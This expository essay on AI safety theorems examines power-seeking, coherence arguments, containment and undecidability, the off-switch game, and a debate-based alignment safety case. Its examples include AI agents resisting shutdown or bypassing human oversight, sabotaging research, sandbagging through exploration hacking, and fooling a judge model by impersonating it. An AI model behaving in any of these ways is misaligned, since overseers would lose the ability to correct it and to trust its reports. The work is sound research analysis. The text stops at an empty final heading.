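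| Subject | What the mathematics establishes | What people cite it for | Linking premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | For most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best policy keeps options open. | Advanced AI will seek power and resist shutdown. | Training picks goals much as a random draw would. |
| Coherence | An agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. | Capable AI will maximize expected utility. | Capable AI will satisfy the axioms. |
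| Undecidability | No program can decide, for every program, whether it will do harm. | Nobody can contain a superintelligence. | Containment requires such a program. |
| Off-switch | A machine that is unsure what a rational person wants lets that person switch it off. | Uncertainty about its goals makes AI accept shutdown. | Real machines and people fit the model. |

### Do most goals lead an agent to seek power?

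*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in Markov decision processes, which have a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between states, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. The agent's reward depends only on the final outcome, and we draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy stays on with probability 2/3. If staying on gave access to 999 outcomes, the probability would be 99.9%.

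The general theorem by Turner and colleagues counts the ways of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states, so it does not assume that anyone draws rewards at random. If shutting down has a reward of 3 and the other outcomes have 2 and 1, the optimal policy shuts down. But staying on is optimal in four of the six ways to arrange these numbers. The theorem covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. For any permanent state, at least as many rearrangements make it optimal to end up elsewhere as to end up there, provided the agent has somewhere else it can stay. In Pac-Man, staying alive is better than dying at once under most reward functions, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

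Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s*:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state that offers two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3. An action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

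The paper covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and it states that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. It only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the agent need not be optimal. It is enough that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect its decisions from one outcome to another. But applying the theory to real AI still depends on a condition. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory predicts a tendency to seek power "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

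Turner now thinks this condition is misleading. In reinforcement learning, the reward controls how strongly each training step changes the system. A system trained this way may never adopt reward as its goal. Turner regards the focus on optimal policies as a mistake that he spent thousands of hours on, though he still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose actions to bring about outcomes they care about. He also still worries about people who deliberately build AI agents and give them large projects.

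He also objects to inferring what training will produce by counting possibilities. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers, out of about 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gets those 992 sums right gets most of the others wrong. If training picked at random among the functions that fit, the network would almost certainly have failed on new sums. Instead, it learned to add.

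Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about people in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the two values were swapped. It does not follow that this person could easily have become a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes does not make the person any more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, if training has given an agent a reward of 3 for shutting down, the other arrangements of its rewards describe different agents. We would need to know about the training to say how easily it could have produced one of those agents instead.

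Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with eight connected, harmless states where the agent can only count sheep, in a different way in each. With random rewards, the optimal policy now enters this "Dreamland" with probability 8/10. If we trust the count, engineers can easily fix the problem by adding harmless states. Objecting that a sensible agent would see no real difference between the eight states means giving up the original argument's assumption that each state's reward is a separate draw.

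A defender could reply that the states should represent outcomes the agent distinguishes. An agent with goals in the outside world would probably regard all eight ways of counting sheep as equally useless, but would see many different possibilities in staying on. This seems right for such an agent, but the argument then assumes that the agent has such goals, and only evidence about a particular system can support that.

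In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Among three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. When it makes several decisions in a row, it also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. For example, if it can take one prize today or wait and choose one of four others, it waits with probability 4/5. In many simple sequences of decisions, it also tends to preserve its current desires.

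Keeping options open can mean risking death, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, the agent can stop, which safely ends the game, or pull the trigger, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With ten rounds, the agent has 11 possible plans: stop in one of the ten rounds or never stop. Ten of these begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would start by risking its life about 91% of the time. Gallow concludes that the biases he found at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

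These criticisms weaken the general argument more than specific ones. Although developers don't draw goals at random, they do train agents to complete long tasks, and an agent that has been switched off cannot finish its task. Developers can test whether a particular agent would resist shutdown for that reason. Thorstad's own evidence on this point is thin. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. This shows that the model can recognise the right answer in a conversation, but not how it would behave if it controlled a laboratory.

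### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, multiplies the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest total. Many arguments about AI risk assume that advanced AI will behave like this, with "coherence theorems" as support. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the idea with someone whose preferences among cities are circular, and who therefore pays for one taxi ride after another only to end up back at the start. A series of trades that drains an agent's money in this way is called a money pump. The argument is that a capable agent would avoid pointless losses and must therefore maximize expected utility. Authors often add that such an agent would probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

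The theorem people most often have in mind is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities. It establishes that an agent's choices fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other.
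- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after mixing both with the same chance of a third lottery.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

Elliott Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* points out that this theorem is not about avoidable losses. Dutch book arguments are about losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding losses with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. According to Thornley, no theorem establishes that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a pointless loss.

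Thornley's argument depends on completeness. Suppose the pump's agent has no preference between better pain relief (A) and a more alert patient (B). An indifferent agent would choose B if the pain relief were slightly reduced (A−), but an agent with a "preferential gap" would still have no preference between A− and B, even though it prefers A to A−.

Such an agent might turn down A in order to choose later between B and A−, and then pick A−, which is worse than A. But its preferences don't require it to pick A−. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down, which would lead the agent to take B. He proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which choices are coming,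 and that it can work out in advance what it would do later.

Published money-pump arguments for the other three axioms don't fill the gap, because the most careful of them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness too.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and wanted a more compelling case against completeness. Others objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since there are real theorems showing that avoiding a certain kind of loss implies a certain kind of consistency. This dispute is partly about words. Such theorems exist, but nobody in the exchange produced one proving that avoiding losses requires maximizing expected utility.

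A better reply is to claim only that there is a pressure towards goal-directedness, not a guarantee of it, as *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) does. Agents that waste resources may lose out to agents that don't, and developers may train the waste away. Thornley's policy does not refute this, because it shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses, not that training will produce such an agent. But the strength of the pressure is an empirical question that no theorem settles.

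A perfect maximizer of expected utility might be harmless, because the axioms do not restrict what an agent values. An agent that cares most about stopping when a nurse tells it to can satisfy all four axioms. The argument also needs a premise about the agent's goals to show that the agent is dangerous, so it has the same problem as the theorem about power.

### Does undecidability make containment impossible?

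Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose a checker for the pump could decide, for every program, whether it would ever harm a patient. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* without access to the pump and then, if *P* stops, delivers a lethal dose. The new program harms the patient exactly when *P* stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

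Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply computability theory to AI systems far more capable than people in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume that a superintelligence would include a program able to run any other program, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating this program, which they argue is impossible in theory and in practice, so they conclude that total containment is impossible. The press release was headed *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, but its text describes a narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

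The headline follows only if controlling an AI system requires an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. Engineers need an answer only for the program they intend to use, and they can choose one that is easy to verify, such as the limiter or any of the 239 entry points for which Claude wrote proofs. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a definite and correct answer, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know" and is otherwise always right. A hospital can use such a checker and reject every program that gets a "don't know".

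Engineers can also restrict a program without predicting what it will do. The proof of claim A makes no assumptions about the agent, so if claims C and D are true, the dose stays within the limit even if the agent runs any program that Turing's argument can construct. The agent is not totally contained, since it might persuade a nurse to raise the limit, but persuasion is hard to prevent for reasons other than undecidability.

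A real computer also has finite memory and therefore a finite number of possible states. A checker could in principle examine all of them, but there are so many that doing so would take far too much computation.

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) likewise argues that the result does not rule out practical work on safety. Pearson (2016) had already raised a version of this objection in an article for the technology site Motherboard, suggesting that people might make an AI behave properly from the start even if no algorithm could predict its behaviour. Alfonseca answered that he did not believe anyone could make sure a superintelligent AI would never cause harm. He may be right, since developers do not choose large neural networks for ease of verification and nobody has proved that one is harmless. But these reasons for pessimism concern the state of engineering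 and do not depend on Turing's theorem.

### Will an uncertain machine let people switch it off?

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a more reassuring theorem. A robot tries to maximize the value of its actions to a human but is unsure what that value is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game in which chance first picks the action's value, which only the human knows.

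If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when its value is not negative, the robot never does better by bypassing her. It strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Let *U* be the value of the action. The benefit of waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once.

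Suppose the pump's agent can give an extra dose at once or wait for a nurse to allow or stop it. The dose is worth +10 if it helps the patient and −20 if it harms her. The table shows how much the agent estimates it would gain from each choice. An error means the nurse stops a good dose or allows a bad one.

| Agent's confidence that the dose is good | Nurse's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Agent's choice |
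|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4 | 8 | Wait |
| 80% | 10% | 4 | 6.8 | Wait |
| 80% | 50% | 4 | 2 | Act |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 | Act |

In the first row, Δ is the smaller of 8 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. The third row resembles an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler's decision would carry almost no information about whether something was wrong.

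For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its true value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and human competence therefore favour waiting, while a robot whose best guess is strongly for or against the action has more to lose from a mistaken correction. However, in the paper's simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted made it less useful to the user, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

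The last row of the table shows what happens when the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the patient has failing kidneys, but the agent's model of what is good for her ignores kidneys. The agent is then certain that the dose is good. The nurse stops it with good reason, but the agent can only interpret the nurse's decision as one of her occasional errors. By its own standards, it would have done better to bypass her. This is the most serious objection to citing the theorem as reassurance, because an off switch matters most when the machine is wrong about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a wrong model to future work. They also note that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it can from them and then decide for itself.

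*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a newer theorem that makes the role of uncertainty more precise. In its model, the human communicates her preferences, and the robot uses what she communicates to estimate the value of each action, much as a machine-learning system would. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If she is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave the switch alone, but the theorem does not show that uncertainty is sufficient. In the third row of the table, the agent is uncertain and still bypasses the nurse. Citing the 2025 result to show that uncertain machines accept shutdown therefore reverses the implication.

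Defenders of the approach can reply that designers should never let a machine become certain. If the nurse errs 10% of the time, the agent in the example waits as long as it assigns at least a 5.3% probability to the dose being harmful, even if it cannot think of a reason for the harm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers can choose starting beliefs that favour deferring to people. Such beliefs would help against omissions such as the kidneys. Defenders would still have to show that a trained AI system acts on anything like these beliefs, since developers of language models do not write down a probability for each thing a nurse might want.

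### What a theorem can still do

These disputes are about whether real AI systems fit the theorems' assumptions and, in the case of coherence, also about whether anyone has proved the commonly repeated claim. Nobody in them has found an error in the mathematics, so a machine-checked proof of any of the four results would not settle them. As with the pump, doubt about a linking premise limits confidence in the whole argument, however certain the proved part is.

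General theorems are better at refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough and it need not resemble a real AI system. The results on power-seeking show that an optimal agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if its reward function contains nothing about survival. For optimal agents, this refutes the argument some people have made that an AI system would have no reason to resist being switched off unless its developers programmed it to preserve itself. Rice's theorem refutes any vendor's claim that a scanner can classify every possible program as safe or unsafe. Thornley's policy refutes the claim that only agents that maximize expected utility can avoid money pumps.

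A theorem can also show which assumptions deserve testing. The off-switch results make it worth testing whether the machine can doubt its own judgment and how reliable it thinks the human is. For the pump, engineers could give the agent cases in which a nurse has information it lacks, and record how often it defers to her.

Or they could have the stop button bypass the agent and switch the pump to a safe fallback rate, so that a nurse can stop the agent whether or not it wants to be stopped. The agent's incentives would then matter mainly for what it tells her, because an agent that wanted to continue could still falsely report that the patient was doing well.

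## What does a theorem do in a safety case built on AI debate?

The theorems about power-seeking and shutdown concern AI agents in general. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem as evidence about one AI system in one setting. The safety case is a sketch because the system is hypothetical and much of the evidence would have to come from future research.

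The safety case covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and the argument for it depends on training the agent by debate.

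### How debate works

In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a weaker judge decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The purpose is to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Suppose the pump's agent claims that a limit of 10 mg an hour is safe for a patient. A pharmacist may not have time to review the whole medical record, but an opposing system can pick out one weak point, such as the claim that the patient's kidneys work normally, so that the pharmacist only has to read a blood test.

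Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method and proved a theorem about which problems it lets a judge decide. An efficient judge working alone can solve the problems in the class P. A judge who checks a solution from one AI system can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. With optimal play, a debate of many rounds lets the same judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of items the judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so the judge needs to look at very little of the debate.

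Optimal play may require unlimited computing power. With limited power, a dishonest debater can use an argument with a flaw that neither side can find, which Beth Barnes called an obfuscated argument in 2020. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one cannot tell which to attack.

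### The prover-estimator theorem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side does not have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
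4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains if the probability was wrong in the direction the prover stated, and loses if it was wrong in the other. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so it gains little from obfuscation.

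The theorem guarantees an honest prover a minimum reward, whatever the estimator does, on two conditions. The prover must know the right answer to every subclaim, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being changed from true to false or the reverse,

P(the main answer changes) ≤ ρ × δ

For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. But if a patient is safe only when none of 40 drug interactions applies, ρ is 40. By the sum-of-doubts rule, a 1% doubt about each interaction could add up to a 40% doubt that the patient is safe. Many safety claims have this form, including the pump's top claim.

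The theorem also covers dishonest provers. For each one, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to roughly what it earns for correct answers. This part does not require stability, so a fragile argument loses whether or not it is correct, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. The estimator needs more computation, possibly much more, because the bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten.

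Together, these results show that if both players are close enough to their best strategies, and the two conditions hold on nearly all questions, then

P(the prover's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε

Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate. With ρ = 4, a depth of 3 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only if each condition fails on no more than about 1 question in 25,600.

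Commenting on the forum post that announced the result (Brown-Cohen and Irving 2025, *Prover-Estimator Debate*), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had wanted a way to tell honest complex arguments from dishonest ones, but this protocol rejects both kinds if they are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply in part that the prover needs only one stable argument for each true answer. For mathematical subclaims, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof, they suggest requiring a Lean proof and using debate for the rest.

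An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error. A reviewer who had marked the theorem "proved" based on the preprint would have been too hasty. Machine-checking the proof would probably have exposed the error, but it would not have shown whether real arguments are stable.

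The same three researchers and a colleague have since improved the result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In their protocol, a critic either shows that the prover's argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim at random with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must be misdescribed, so a random pick finds one about a quarter of the time. A debate with three such levels catches the error with a probability of at least about 1/64, and 300 repetitions would catch it more than 99% of the time, whereas checking every branch would mean judging 970,299 claims. The protocol's guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average, and the critic does not need to know which subclaims are false.

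### Where the theorem enters the safety case

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch shortly before the prover-estimator theorem appeared, and left a place for it in their argument. The argument has four key claims, where "honest" means giving correct answers.

| Key claim | What has to be shown | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the agent to play the game well. | Good enough players exist at a realistic cost. | Theorem | Proved, under its assumptions |
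| | Training has stopped improving the players. | Training records | Can be tested |
| | They have settled near the best strategies. | Evidence that they explored enough | Open |
| 2. Playing well means being mostly honest. | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining the full argument. | Theorem | Proved for suitable questions |
| | The full argument leads to the truth. | Theory and trial debates | Judged, partly tested |
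| 3. The agent stays honest in use. | Continued training corrects any drift. | Checks of the training set-up | Judged |
| 4. The use tolerates some errors. | Sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can make. | Threat modelling and a calculation | Judged |

The "full argument" is a hypothetical process in which the debaters expand every subclaim and people judge every branch. This would take far too long, so a debate follows one branch, and training is supposed to make its result match that of the full argument. The theorem supports the claim that the two results match. It does not show that the full argument leads to the truth, because it defines a correct answer as one that the human judgments imply.

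The theorem's contribution to claim 1 is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by constructing one, but nobody could run their procedure because each step needs the true answers. Training therefore has to find such an estimator in some other way. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that certain games are quick to solve if you can write out every strategy in a table, but they acknowledge that debate is not such a game.

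Their paper lists 15 pieces of evidence that a full safety case would need. Two are the proofs, and two more are blank. The blanks are for evidence that real questions have stable arguments and evidence that a lack of exploration is the main way training could go wrong, a claim the paper calls "mostly a hunch".

### If training does not explore enough

A system might engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies so that training does not reinforce them. For example, a critic might hide an effective objection from people by never using it. The players could then stop improving while still far from their best strategies. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to them, so the company would have no bound on the agent's error rate.

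The other claims depend on that bound. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage requires 20 bad ones. If the error rate is at most 0.5%, the agent makes an average of at most five errors per run. If these errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. But if poor exploration has left the true rate at 3%, the average is 30, and claim 4 fails even though the theorem and the threat modelling are correct.

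Even a correct bound of 0.5% on the average error rate might not be enough. An agent that makes no errors in three runs and 20 in the fourth has the same average as one that makes five in every run. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and reset the data centre so that runs cannot build on each other. However, an agent could save its errors for a certain kind of question even if its runs cannot communicate. A guarantee for individual questions, like that of Li, Xun and colleagues, would help more than a bound on the average.

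Buhl and colleagues do not know how to obtain a robust guarantee of exploration. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the earlier training had not missed a better strategy for the estimator. But an estimator that was deliberately underperforming could continue to do so during the extra training.

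### If the human judgments are wrong

Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, so the main concern is systematic error. Suppose pharmacists consistently overestimate how quickly a certain group of patients clears a drug. The prover then gets more reward for agreeing with them than for being right. Claim 1 can be true and the theorem can hold while the agent still learns to recommend dangerous limits. Better exploration would make this worse, because the agent would match the mistaken judgments more reliably.

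When a commenter raised systematic bias, Irving split the problem into two questions. The first is whether the full argument is safe even with small changes to its inputs. The second is whether training by debate produces one of those slightly changed versions. The theorem addresses only the second question, and bias can make the answer to the first "no".

Stability limits how much damage wrong judgments can do, but the limit is loose. Errors can grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so with ρ = 4 and three levels, a 1% chance of error in each human judgment could become a 64% chance of error in the final answer. This worst case requires the errors to coincide in an unlucky way, which is more likely if they are systematic than if they are random. To keep the final error below 5% even in this worst case, each judgment would have to be wrong less than 0.08% of the time.

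People could also judge every subclaim correctly and still reach a false conclusion if the prover changes a word's meaning between subclaims, as with the two meanings of "the limit" in the pump argument. Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate does not catch this, although an older form of debate with cross-examination does.

### Experiments on the unproved steps

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, training barely changed the prover, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how training works. Their evidence does not establish this, because their models had at most 8 billion parameters and their debates were shallow.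 The players never came near their best strategies, so the experiment did not test the theorem. It does show that claim 1 can fail even when no model is deliberately holding back.

In a much larger and more encouraging experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for instance by impersonating it in inserted comments, and became less accurate as training continued. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. This gives some support to claim 3, since a company that keeps training a deployed agent often cannot measure when the agent's accuracy starts to fall.

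However, training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why debate levelled off below that. Reviewers of claim 1 would need to explain such a plateau. Until the researchers limited the length of critiques, the critic also fooled the judge with long ones, which they think would probably happen by default. The theorem does not cover their result because they used a simple exchange of a solution and a critique. They caution that mathematics may be easier to judge than questions with no clear answer.

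The choice of judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with having the judge read only the answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, the paper found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. Debate helped people correct their judgments, but it did not reliably help weaker AI models. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. This is a problem for the sketch because people could not judge enough debates to train a model, so Buhl and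 colleagues would use an AI system to simulate them. A simulator that responds to debate differently from people would undermine claim 2 even if the people were reliable.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on the time of release. The debate sketch partly answers this objection because it has training continue while the system is in use. But the sketch covers only research sabotage in detail, and leaves malicious code and the agent's escape from the data centre to be covered by similar arguments elsewhere.

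### What the authors consider unsolved

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and name five areas for research.

They wanted better debate protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments, need less computation, do not require stability, and cope with shifting definitions and human bias. The theorem has since dealt with obfuscated arguments where stable arguments are available. But Li, Xun and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on fragile arguments if it can only query human judgment as a black box. Removing the need for stability would therefore require a further assumption about how people judge.

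Experiments have not yet established how often real questions have stable arguments, or whether training reliably reaches good strategies. Neither Guan and Hou nor Kenton and colleagues tested deep debates with deliberately hidden flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute, where Buhl and colleagues did this work, lists finding a protocol that provably prevents exploration hacking as an open problem. The institute also asks whether the estimator could block questions that exploit human bias.

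In high-stakes uses, a single error can cause a disaster before continued training corrects it, so claims 3 and 4 no longer hold. One proposal is to generate many possible actions and check them by debate before the agent takes any.

An agent can do harm without stating anything false, so honesty does not guarantee safe behaviour. For example, the pump's agent could correctly report every dose it gave but omit that the patient was still in pain.

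## Do formal parts make reviewers overconfident?

Two of the 15 pieces of evidence in the debate safety case are proofs. They don't support the other 13, but reviewers might still trust those more because they appear beside mathematics. With the pump, a committee that sees a proof of claim A might be less likely to notice that underdosing makes claim E false. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, but experiments on related tasks give some indication.

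### Graydon's survey and the errors in real arguments

Graydon surveyed twenty papers from four digital libraries and found no substantial evidence in them that formalization helps. Only one paper tried to show that real safety arguments contain the kind of error a proof checker could catch, and only Rushby openly described the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing. Graydon selected the papers alone and read only the first sixty results of the searches that returned the most, so he may have missed some. The survey also contains no experiment showing that formal parts mislead reviewers. The survey is evidence that the question was open, but its newest papers date from 2014.

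The paper that looked for real errors relied on Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the researchers independently read three published safety cases: one for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and a preliminary one for all European airspace. They agreed on a list of 45 fallacies. The examples in the table are invented.

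| Kind of fallacy | Number | How it might look in the pump's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The hospital has a training manual, so nurses set the limit correctly. |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | "The limit" means two different numbers. |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The clinical data leave out patients with failing kidneys. |
| Red herring | 5 | The manufacturer has won awards for design. |
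| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 | Five sensors were accurate, so all of them are. |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The limiter works, so the patient is getting enough of the drug. |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The limiter and the motor each passed their tests, so they work together. |

Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form that remains visible if you replace every term with a meaningless symbol. An example is "if the limiter fails, the alarm sounds; the alarm sounded; so the limiter failed". A proof checker would reject that step, but it would not catch any of the errors in the table if the argument's author wrote them in as premises.

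For instance, all but one of the 16 cases of wrong reasons came from a single inference that the aircraft argument used repeatedly. In one place, the conclusion was that there was enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Three of the four premises were only that someone had specified various aspects of the training. To formalize this, an engineer would add a rule that specified training is valid training, and the checker would accept the rule. Rushby could reply that the engineer would notice how weak the rule is once it is written down. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how often engineers notice such rules.

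The two fallacies of composition show a different limit. Both arguments were about the whole airspace, but they covered each region separately and left out what happens when controllers hand an aircraft over to the next region. A theorem prover can use information about how real regions interact only if someone supplies it.

Greenwell and colleagues examined only three safety cases, chosen partly because non-specialists could follow them. Arguments written in prose and diagrams also seldom contain strict deductions, so there are few opportunities for formal fallacies. The counts are therefore good evidence that real arguments contain errors a checker would miss, but weaker evidence that a checker would find nothing.

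### A valid proof about the Desert Bank

Graydon gives a short example of an error that passes a mechanical check. It has three premises, written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. In English, they are that the Desert Bank is a bank, that banks are next to rivers, and that if X is a kind of Z and Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y. From these, Prolog validly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. But the first premise is true only if "bank" means a company that holds money, and the second only if it means the land beside a river. Prolog can't detect this because both premises contain the same symbol, `bank`.

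This mistake is harder to spot in a long argument about a technical term than in three lines about a familiar word. The reviewer checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of "uplift", the help an AI system gives an attacker, which may have a stricter meaning in the higher claims than in the claims that support them. Suppose a test shows that a model gives beginners no uplift, and a higher claim says that it gives no attacker any uplift. If the symbol `no_uplift` stands for both, the proof is formally valid even though the test included no experts.

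The Desert Bank shows that a checker can miss an equivocation. Only experiments with readers can show whether the notation also makes people more likely to miss it.

### Experiments with readers

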